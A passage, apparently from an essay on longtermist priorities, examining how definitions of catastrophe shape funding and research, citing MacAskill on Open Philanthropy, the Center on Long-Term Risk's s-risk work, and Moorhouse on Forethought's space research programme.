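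The evidence about funders is thinner. MacAskill writes that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, would not want to fund many areas of flourishing work, unlike work on AI takeover and pandemics. He sees this as a reason for people interested in flourishing work to save money for it. His remark is second-hand and doesn't establish why the foundation would decline. The foundation might define catastrophe more narrowly, or it might doubt that the work would succeed.

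The Center on Long-Term Risk's focus on s-risks led it to study malicious AI personas and threats between AI systems. Moorhouse reports that Forethought has a research programme on space, which matters far more if unused galaxies count as a loss. A Forethought employee writes in *The case for trying to make good futures better* that the Better Futures essays considerably changed their own view of the best thing to do.

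Even at Forethought, the choice of definition may matter less than these examples suggest. Moorhouse says that concern for the very distant future rarely determines which of its possible projects he thinks are most important, because most of the issues could matter enormously within people's lifetimes. There are also near-term reasons for the space programme, including the role of satellites in security and the possibility of data centres in orbit.
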